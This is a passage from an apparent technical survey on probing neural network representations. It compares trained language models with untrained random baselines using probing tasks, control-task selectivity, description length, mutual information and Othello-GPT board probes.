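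To compare the encoders at equal width, Wieting and Kiela also projected the InferSent and SkipThought embeddings to 24,576 dimensions with random matrices. SkipThought's score fell on eight of the ten tasks. InferSent's fell on five and rose on four, and most of the drop in its average came from one test of how closely two sentences are related, where its score fell from 88.5 to 79.5. The echo state network had a higher average than the projected InferSent but a lower one than InferSent at its original width.

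Projecting InferSent's output to 24,576 values only partly equalizes the comparison. On single sentences, those values still span at most 4,096 dimensions, whereas a random encoder of that width computes 24,576 separate nonlinear features. The projection therefore gives InferSent as many columns as the random encoder but less varied features, and the extra columns can still make the fit worse. Training InferSent at the larger width would have been a better test.

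Tasks on sentence pairs are a partial exception. Their classifier receives the products and absolute differences of the two embeddings, which are nonlinear functions of them, so projecting the embeddings first can change what information the classifier can use. InferSent's largest gains and losses both came on such tasks.

### Word identity and word order

Width helps on the downstream tasks, but those tasks don't show which concepts it makes easier to decode. To test this, Wieting and Kiela applied the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues to encoders of fixed width.

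| Task (accuracy, %) | Averaged embeddings, 300 | Random projection, 4,096 | Random LSTM, 4,096 | Echo state network, 4,096 | InferSent, 4,096 | SkipThought, 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 60.5 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Word content | 87.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tree depth | 32.0 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Top-level phrases | 62.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
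| Swapped words | 50.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject number | 78.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Object number | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Odd word out | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Swapped clauses | 53.8 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Word content accuracy rose from 87.5% with the 300-dimensional average to 97.1% with the 4,096-dimensional random projection, higher than with either trained encoder. Max pooling may explain the increase. In a ten-word sentence, each word supplies the highest value on about a tenth of the dimensions on average. That is about 30 dimensions at width 300 but about 410 at width 4,096, so far more dimensions can carry information about a particular word.

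The random projection's accuracy at detecting swapped words stayed at chance, at 50.0% and 49.8%. The projection ignores word order, so swapping two words leaves the embedding unchanged at any width. The recurrent encoders process words in order, and the random LSTM reached 55.2% and the echo state network 62.9%.

The gain over random therefore depends heavily on which random encoder is used. On swapped words, InferSent scored 7.5 points above the random projection and 2.1 above the random LSTM, but 5.6 below the echo state network. The random LSTM is the closest of the three to an untrained InferSent, so 2.1 points is the best of these estimates of what training added.

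Some properties that seem grammatical behave much like word content. The random projection raised accuracy on top-level phrases by 8.6 points, even though it ignores word order. Conneau and colleagues point out that individual words reveal some structures, since a question of a certain form must contain a word such as "how". A probe can also do well on tense without finding the main verb, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence.

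### Architecture at equal width

Wieting and Kiela's results also cast doubt on part of the case that architectures build in useful assumptions. All three of their random encoders scored at chance on the odd-word-out task, whereas Conneau and colleagues had reported 73.3% for their untrained LSTM. If the architecture itself supplied the ability, a wider random LSTM should not have done so much worse.

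The two LSTMs differed in their word embeddings and other details, so the cause is uncertain, but padding is a plausible one. Programs usually process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with dummy symbols. If max pooling includes these symbols, a sentence's embedding can depend on the length of the other sentences in its batch. Wieting and Kiela found that the InferSent paper had pooled over padding, and warned that padding, pooling and sorting can favour some methods on some tasks. In the original experiments, the untrained LSTM without max pooling scored only 51.1% on the odd word out, and the max-pooling version's score barely changed during training.

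*Neural Language Priors* (Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues, 2019) tested the architectural claim more broadly. It repeated the three random encoders at 4,096 dimensions and added random versions of a convolutional network, a self-attention network and a TreeLSTM, which combines words according to the sentence's parse tree. On eight downstream tasks, almost none of them clearly beat the random projection. The one exception was the TreeLSTM on question type, a task that depends on syntax, where it scored 90.3% against the projection's 88.5%. Wider convolutional windows lowered the scores, and adding word positions to the self-attention network made little difference.

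Self-attention is the core of the transformer, yet its random version averaged about 4 points below the random projection. Random attention weights mix the words arbitrarily, so there is little reason to expect a probe to do better on the mixture than on the words themselves. An architecture that performs very well after training can therefore still have a low random baseline.

Tuning also affects the baseline. Enguehard and colleagues ran the echo state network with fixed settings, and it averaged about 4 points less than Wieting and Kiela's tuned version on the same eight tasks. That difference is more than twice InferSent's average lead over the best random encoders, so a poorly tuned random baseline can account for much of the apparent gain from training.

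### The contribution of word embeddings

The random encoders had no trained weights of their own, but the pretrained word embeddings they received already held a lot of information. Wieting and Kiela conclude that much of the power of sentence embeddings appears to come from these word embeddings, which even random encoders can use.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports evidence for this from encoders trained on sentence inference, starting with either pretrained or random word embeddings. Probe accuracy dropped sharply for all models that started with random embeddings, even though training also adjusted those embeddings. Much of what a probe finds in an encoder with pretrained word embeddings may therefore come from that pretraining.

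Random word embeddings still carry some information because they give each word a distinct code. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), suitably post-processed random embeddings beat BERT on several tasks. They worked better on short texts and on text unlike BERT's training data, such as computer code. But when grouping news articles by topic, they reached at most 43.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for BERT. Two articles on the same subject often use different words, and random embeddings don't encode that those words are related.

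### The equal-dimension rule in later work

Rücklé, Eger and colleagues (2018) objected to unequal widths before Wieting and Kiela did. In *Concatenated Power Mean Word Embeddings as Universal Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations*, they joined several kinds of averaged word embeddings into one longer vector, which closed much of the gap to more complex encoders such as InferSent. Like Wieting and Kiela's method, theirs needed no trained encoder, but it got its extra width from different kinds of averages instead of random weights.

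Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, advised researchers to compare embeddings of the same or similar size. They trained word embeddings of increasing size, averaged them over each sentence and found that scores rose with width but by less and less. At equal width, two well-known trained encoders, with 512 and 700 dimensions, had little or no advantage over these averages. They also recommended using a nonlinear classifier as well as logistic regression, which favours wide embeddings.

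Other researchers continued to use random encoders as a standard baseline. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, probed random LSTMs alongside other encoders in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They found that the ranking of encoders can change with the type of classifier and the number of training examples, so equal width does not guarantee a stable ranking. *On the impressive performance of randomly weighted encoders in summarization tasks* (2020) extended the idea to text generation by fixing an encoder's random weights and training only the decoder that writes the summary.

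Equal width is harder to arrange with today's embedding models. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) reports that every ready-made model it could find above 1,024 dimensions was built on an LLM, so width and type of model vary together. The paper therefore projected one such model's embeddings from 4,096 to 1,024 dimensions. On a 77-class task with five labelled examples per class, the probe's accuracy changed only from 0.720 to 0.719. The paper concluded that the behaviour it had observed depended on the model and not on its width. However, both widths exceed the number of training examples (385), so the result may not hold for probes fitted on much more data.

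## Part-of-speech probes on untrained language models

Language models produce activations for every word in a sentence, so researchers can also probe for properties of a single word in context, most often its part of speech. "Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love", so tagging every word correctly requires context. But most words nearly always have the same tag. On standard English news text, a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag is right about 90% of the time, so trained and untrained networks can differ only within the remaining 10 percentage points or so if both match that baseline.

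### The amount of labelled data

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares how much syntax LSTM encoders learn from four training tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, predicting the next sentence, and reproducing the input. The encoders had the same width, 1,000 activations per word, and learned from the same kind of text. Zhang and Bowman also probed an untrained encoder whose weights, including the word embeddings, were random.

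Zhang and Bowman's probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. It predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags, which describe in more detail how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, a verb's supertag shows whether the verb takes an object. They trained the probe on all the labelled training sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them.

| Task and share of labels used | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained encoder, first layer | Translation encoder, best layer | Bidirectional language model, best layer |
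|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the part-of-speech labels, the language model beat the untrained encoder by only 3.2 points. With 1% of the labels, about 400 sentences, it led by 20.3 points. The language model's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, while the untrained encoder's fell by about 19, to below that of the simple word rule. The gain over an untrained network therefore depends on how many labelled examples the probe is trained on, even when both networks stay the same.

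A second untrained encoder with different random weights scored within 0.1 points of the first on parts of speech, so random variation in the initial weights does not explain these differences.

The untrained encoder also beat some trained ones. When the probe was trained on all the labels, it outscored every encoder trained to reproduce its input. On supertags it scored 85.4%, slightly above the 84.9% of the best language model that read only from left to right. The two were equally wide, but the untrained encoder read in both directions and so had access to the words that follow. A random baseline can therefore be misleading if it matches the trained model's width but not its architecture.

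### Word identity in untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. If an untrained layer's activations encode the words around the current one, a probe with enough examples can learn which tag goes with each combination of words. A small training set contains too few of the combinations for this to work, which would explain why the untrained encoder did so well with all the labels and so badly with 1% of them.

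To test the idea, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from the activations at a given position. For example, given the activations for the last word of "I love NLP", the probe might have to predict "I", the word two places earlier. The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the data.

In both trained and untrained encoders, the first layer did better on this test for immediate neighbours and the second for more distant words. Every trained encoder did worse than the untrained ones, so the trained encoders' advantage in predicting part-of-speech tags is unlikely to come from a better record of the exact neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman concluded that training had taught the encoders real syntactic features.

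### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang studied memorisation by the probe itself. Their control task for part of speech assigns each word a fixed label drawn at random from the 45 tags, with common tags drawn more often. Even a probe that memorised every training label would have to guess the labels of test words that weren't in the training data.

A second control task covers dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

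The table shows accuracy on real and control labels, and selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies), for the first contextual layer of ELMo. ELMo is a 2018 language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers of width 1,024. For dependency edges, the probe is bilinear instead of linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations of two words together.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
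|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
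| Linear or bilinear, tuned for selectivity | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, tuned for selectivity | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, tuned for selectivity | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

All nine part-of-speech probes scored between 97.0% and 97.5% on real tags, but their accuracy on the control task, which requires memorising random tags, ranged from 64.0% to 94.1%. The linear probe memorised many of the random tags, and the default probe with one hidden layer was 21.6 points more accurate on them but only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags.

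Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple, but it barely improved the selectivity of the nonlinear part-of-speech probes. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights also helped. Using fewer training examples helped on part-of-speech tagging, but on dependency edges it also reduced accuracy on the real task.

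### Selectivity of a random ELMo layer

Hewitt and Liang also probed an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. In this report's terms, it is a block-randomised copy. Each control accuracy below is the accuracy they report for a linear probe minus its selectivity.

| Representation | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
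| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the random one, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher. With a nonlinear probe, it was 0.1 points less accurate. Hewitt and Liang take the higher selectivity to mean that the probe relies much less on word identity with the second layer, so its accuracy must come from other properties of the representation.

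The difference in selectivity calls for some caution because it is the sum of the 0.3-point gain in accuracy and a 10.5-point fall in control accuracy. Nearly all of it therefore arises because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. That fits their interpretation, but it would also happen if training had made word identity harder to read without making parts of speech any easier to read.

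The random baseline was weaker on dependency edges. The bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the random LSTM and 84.5% on ELMo's second layer, while ELMo's first layer beat the random LSTM by almost 10 points. A word's identity reveals much less about which other word it depends on than about its part of speech.

### Why selectivity need not cancel width

Selectivity removes the effect of width only if extra width raises accuracy on the real task and the control task by the same amount. There is no reason to expect this, even though both tasks use the same activations, because the real labels usually have some orderly relation to the input and the control labels have none.

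Suppose a researcher probes two untrained layers, of widths 128 and 1,024, for a property with two classes. The text contains 1,500 different words, and each word is treated as a single point in the control task. By Cover's count, the narrow layer has a capacity of 256 random labels and the wide one 2,048. A linear probe on the wide layer can almost certainly memorise all 1,500 labels, while one on the narrow layer must get many wrong. If the text contained only 100 different words, a probe on either layer could memorise every label. The other figures in this table are invented.

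| Different words | Width | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 128 | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| 1,500 | 1,024 | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| 100 | 128 | 80% | 100% | −20 points |
| 100 | 1,024 | 90% | 100% | −10 points |

With a vocabulary of 1,500 words, the wider layer is 10 points more accurate on the real task but 28 points less selective. With 100 words, it is 10 points more selective. Neither layer is trained, and the sign of the selectivity difference depends only on vocabulary size. So a difference in selectivity between a small network and a large one could come from width alone.

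An untrained copy avoids this problem because it has the same width as the trained network. To use selectivity across model sizes, a researcher can compute it for both networks at each size and compare the two values.

### Control accuracy depends on the network and the concept

The usual argument for control tasks is that a representation cannot encode random labels, so control accuracy measures the probe's own ability to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer language model. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, resetting all the model's weights to random values should not have changed it.

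| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control, trained | Part of speech, untrained | Control, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell with all three methods, and the drop was largest for prompting. Prompting places a string of learned vectors in front of the input, and the frozen model then predicts the label without a separate classifier.

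The methods also ranked in opposite ways under the two kinds of baseline. Prompting ranked worst of the three by selectivity, with 19.8 points on the trained model. But on the untrained model its accuracy was barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself.

The untrained GPT-2 scored far lower on parts of speech than Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which reached 93.7%. The architectures, datasets and probes all differed, and the GPT-2 probes were trained for only one pass through the data, so part of the difference may come from the fitting procedure. Training raised control accuracy in GPT-2 but lowered it in ELMo, where the random layer scored highest, so training can make word identity easier or harder to decode with a probe.

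Control accuracy also has to be judged against the difficulty of the concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Two of the concepts were dependency length (the distance and direction between a word and the word it depends on) and dependency depth (the number of dependency links between a word and the root of its sentence).

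Selectivity was negative for both length and depth at every point in training. The random labels depend on word identity, which is easy to read from the activations, whereas length and depth depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value did not mean that the models had learned nothing about these concepts. Control scores changed very little during training, so in these models they depended more on the concept than on the stage of training.

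Selectivity can also exceed the real score. For statistics about short sequences of words, Wang and colleagues put different sequences in the training and test sets, so memorising the training labels did not help. The control probes had a negative R² on the test set, and subtracting it pushed selectivity above 1 for some of these statistics. How researchers split the data can therefore change what selectivity measures.

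### Description length

A probe that needs a million examples to reach 96% accuracy gets the same score as one that needs a thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also accounts for this effort. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

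If the sender and receiver already have the same probe, a label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. But the receiver starts without a probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to obtain one. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

The first, the online code, transmits the labels in blocks of growing size. The sender transmits the first block, 0.1% of the data, without any probe. Both sides then fit the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. The total length is

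L = t × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ), summed over i = t+1, …, n

where t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, n is the total number of labels, yᵢ is a label and hᵢ is its list of activations. The probability p always comes from a probe fitted only on earlier blocks. A representation from which the probe learns quickly gives a short code.

The second, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels:

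L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution after fitting, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. It is small if the probe works with imprecise weights or with weights close to what α predicts.

Description length sometimes separated real tags from the random tags of a control task when accuracy was misleading. With ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. The variational method also removed unneeded units from the probe. On the first contextual layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and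 260 for random ones.

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a block-randomised copy on seven tasks. The table gives accuracy and online code length for the embeddings and the first contextual layer.

| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Accuracy: random layer | Accuracy: trained layer | Kilobits: embeddings | Kilobits: random layer | Kilobits: trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
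| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

Part-of-speech accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the trained and random layers, but the description length was 53% greater for the random layer. On phrase types, it was 90% greater. Voita and Titov conclude that description length distinguishes trained from random representations when accuracy does not.

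The contrast is partly due to presentation, since accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% correspond to error rates of 2.2% and 4.3%, so the random layer also led to almost twice as many errors. On parts of speech, the random layer supplies 68% of the improvement in accuracy from the embeddings to the trained layer, and 62% of the saving in bits. The share is lower in bits than in accuracy on all seven tasks. The gap is largest for coreference, where the random layer supplies 27% of the improvement in accuracy but saves no bits, since its code is longer than that of the embeddings. On most tasks, though, the random layer still supplies a good part of the saving, so description length still needs a random baseline.

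Code length's stronger advantage is stability. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed of the part-of-speech probe, accuracy was sometimes higher for ELMo's first layer and sometimes higher for its second. The first layer always had the shorter code, by a clear margin. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in 8 of 10 probe designs, but the real tags had the shorter code in all 10.

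### Information that an encoder cannot add

All these measures compare representations, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question what there is to compare. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's prediction error gives an upper limit on H(T | R) and therefore a lower limit on the information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can find, whatever its complexity.

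The objection follows from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, by which no computation on a variable can increase its information about something else. Let S be the sentence and E the encoder. If different sentences always produce different activations, some function E⁻¹ can recover the sentence from them. Then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; E(S)) ≥ I(T; E⁻¹(E(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last quantities are identical, so all of them must be equal, and the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because sentences can be listed one by one and the possible activations form a continuum, so two sentences would almost never share the same activations. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

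This proof also applies to untrained encoders. An untrained copy that keeps sentences distinct contains the same information as the trained network, so the gain in mutual information over a random network is always zero. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing with perfect probes would reveal facts about language but nothing about the representation.

They also object to control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, even though memory is a normal part of knowing a language.

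Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed embedding regardless of context. BERT appeared to contain more information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. In Turkish, its estimate was lower than fastText's by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its activations also identify the word. They attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, so their estimates also measure how easy the information is to extract.

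### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, suggest that a probe reading one word's activations might predict the tag from a compressed record of the neighbouring words, even if those activations contain no representation of grammar. They call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that researchers should be able to reject it before claiming to have found linguistic structure.

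The neighbouring-word test was repeated on trained models, with more than 8,000 possible answers. A probe on a single word's BERT activations correctly predicted the next word 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. It was about 44% for either immediate neighbour in ELMo's first contextual layer. These figures are conservative because a probe that recovers only a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, may do just as well at tagging.

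Kunz and Kuhlmann then ask whether existing baselines can reject the hypothesis:

- **Random word embeddings** contain no information about neighbouring words, so beating them says nothing about whether the probe uses such information.
- **Control tasks** test only how well the probe can memorise.
- **Trained embeddings without context** also lack the neighbouring words.
- **Encoders with random weights** do contain information about the neighbours, which makes them the strongest baseline of the four. But a trained encoder might beat them only because it compresses the context in a more useful way.

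The last point is also a reply to Zhang and Bowman. Their test showed that trained encoders preserve the identities of neighbouring words less accurately than untrained ones. It did not rule out that trained encoders represent this information more usefully, for instance by giving similar words similar activations. Whether such a representation already counts as syntax is partly a question of definition, and Kunz and Kuhlmann note that the field does not clearly distinguish learning a task from extracting structure.

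Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that limiting the probe's training data does not always favour the trained layers. With at most about 1,000 examples, the probe predicted dependency labels better from BERT's context-free embeddings than from its sixth layer. The embeddings identify each word more clearly, which probably helped the probe quickly learn simple rules, such as which label goes with "the". Zhang and Bowman had found the opposite pattern, but their smallest training set was larger and they compared against an untrained encoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that restricted probes can support claims about how easy a task is to learn from a representation, but not yet about linguistic structure.

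### Ease of access as a property of the network

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder may make information easier to extract even though it adds none, which is the main reply to their objection. They recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov's description length is one attempt, because it measures the effort needed to learn the probe as well as the errors that remain.

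In the ten-input parity task, the input determines the parity exactly, but a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum, can read almost none of it from a random layer. The probe could read all of it from a network trained on the task, even though training would add no information about the parity.

This limit also applies to later layers of the network, because each one computes only weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, not every possible function of the input. Later layers can therefore use information in an accessible form that they might not be able to extract from the raw input. Training can make information more accessible in this way, though a probe can't establish that later layers use it.

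How easily information can be extracted from a representation always depends on the probe, including the width of its input. Kunz and Kuhlmann demonstrate this with ELMo's word embeddings, which are half as wide as its contextual layers. They matched the widths by joining each embedding to an exact copy of itself, which adds no information or new features. Final accuracy on dependency labels hardly changed, rising from 72.7% to 72.9%. With few training examples, however, the doubled embeddings gave much better results than the originals. They beat ELMo's first contextual layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples, whereas the original embeddings never beat that layer.

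The likely reason is that each fitting step adjusts the weights on both copies, so the probe's predictions change about twice as fast. Measures that reward fast learning, including the online code, could therefore favour a wider layer even if its extra activations add no information. To make the comparison fair, an untrained copy of the same width can be probed with the same number of examples and the same fitting procedure. The gain over the untrained copy measures how much easier training made it for that probe to predict the concept. It does not show that the network represents grammar the way a linguist would describe it.

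## Untrained networks on board games and arithmetic

Random baselines are easier to interpret in small algorithmic networks than in language models because a short program labels every input correctly and researchers know exactly which calculation each concept requires. The baselines still range from chance to a perfect score, depending on the concept and how researchers code it.

### Probes for the Othello board

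In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. An occupied tile never becomes empty again, but its colour can change many times. Othello-GPT receives only the sequence of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty from the 512 activations after each of the model's eight layers, and did the same for a network with random weights. Their nonlinear probes had one hidden layer.

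| Layer | Linear probe, untrained (% error) | Linear probe, trained | Nonlinear probe, untrained | Nonlinear probe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

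Training the network reduces a linear probe's error by at most 7.4 percentage points and a nonlinear probe's error by up to 24.5 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

A linear probe on the untrained network is about as accurate as guessing from a record of which tiles are occupied. Random layers can easily preserve that record because it is a linear function of the moves. About 47% of tiles are occupied on average, so a probe that identified all of them but guessed their colours at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. The linear probe does slightly worse than this on the untrained network and only slightly better on the trained one.

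The untrained network also helps answer a common objection to nonlinear probes, that they may learn the task themselves. If the nonlinear probe could work out the colour changes from a record of the moves, it would probably have done so on the untrained network too, but its error rate there was only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than the linear probe's.

Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games between human players instead of 20 million synthetic ones. It played worse, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Its probes also improved less over the random-network baseline. At layer 4, the nonlinear probe's error was 9.4%, compared with 3.4% for the network trained on synthetic games.

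### Black and white, or mine and yours

The weak result for linear probes depended on the labels. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. If a network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read who owns the disc but not its colour, because no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. This is the XOR pattern again, and a nonlinear probe can learn it.

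In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and fitted linear probes to the same trained network. Accuracy rose from about 75% with colour labels to as much as 99.6% with ownership labels. A similar probe in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reached 99.4% at layer 5 on 1,000 held-out games.

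The new labels might simply be easier to predict. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by predicting the board from simple facts about the moves, without any network activations. The richest set of facts describes how the board would look if no disc ever changed colour.

| Information available | Black, white or empty (% accuracy) | Mine, yours or empty (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and tile position | 62 | 62 |
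| The same, plus whether the tile was among the last four moves, who played it and its distance from the last move | 66 | 66 |
| The same, plus whether, when and by whom the tile was ever played | 80 | 81 |
| Othello-GPT activations, linear probe | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Othello-GPT activations, nonlinear probe | 89.2 | 98.5 |

Relabelling barely changed how well these facts predict the board, so the linear probe's accuracy must have jumped because the new labels better match how the trained network stores the board. If an untrained network scores about the same under both codings, at roughly 73%, the linear probe's gain over the untrained network rises from about 7 points to about 26. The gain therefore measures both how much the network learned and how well the chosen labels fit it.

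The 26-point gain is only an estimate, because the published baseline for the new coding is unreliable. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a randomly initialised network. Guessing that every tile is empty would be right about 53% of the time, and a properly fitted probe should at least match that. The low figure probably reflects a fitting problem, and using it as the baseline would inflate the gain to more than 60 points.

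Garg's results also show that an untrained network can be too weak a baseline. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the linear colour probe beat the untrained network by about 7 points, but its best accuracy of 79.6% is no higher than the 80% that disc placement alone allows. It therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear ownership probe does provide such evidence, because it closes 92% of the gap between 81% and 100%. Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per tile, so their accuracies may be underestimates.

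A large gain also does not show that the network uses the information. To test this, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, as if a disc had changed owner, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated such tests on smaller networks. First-layer probes scored about the same in networks with one, four and eight layers, but the one-layer network chose its moves without using the board information that the probe found.

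### Random blocks with trained embeddings

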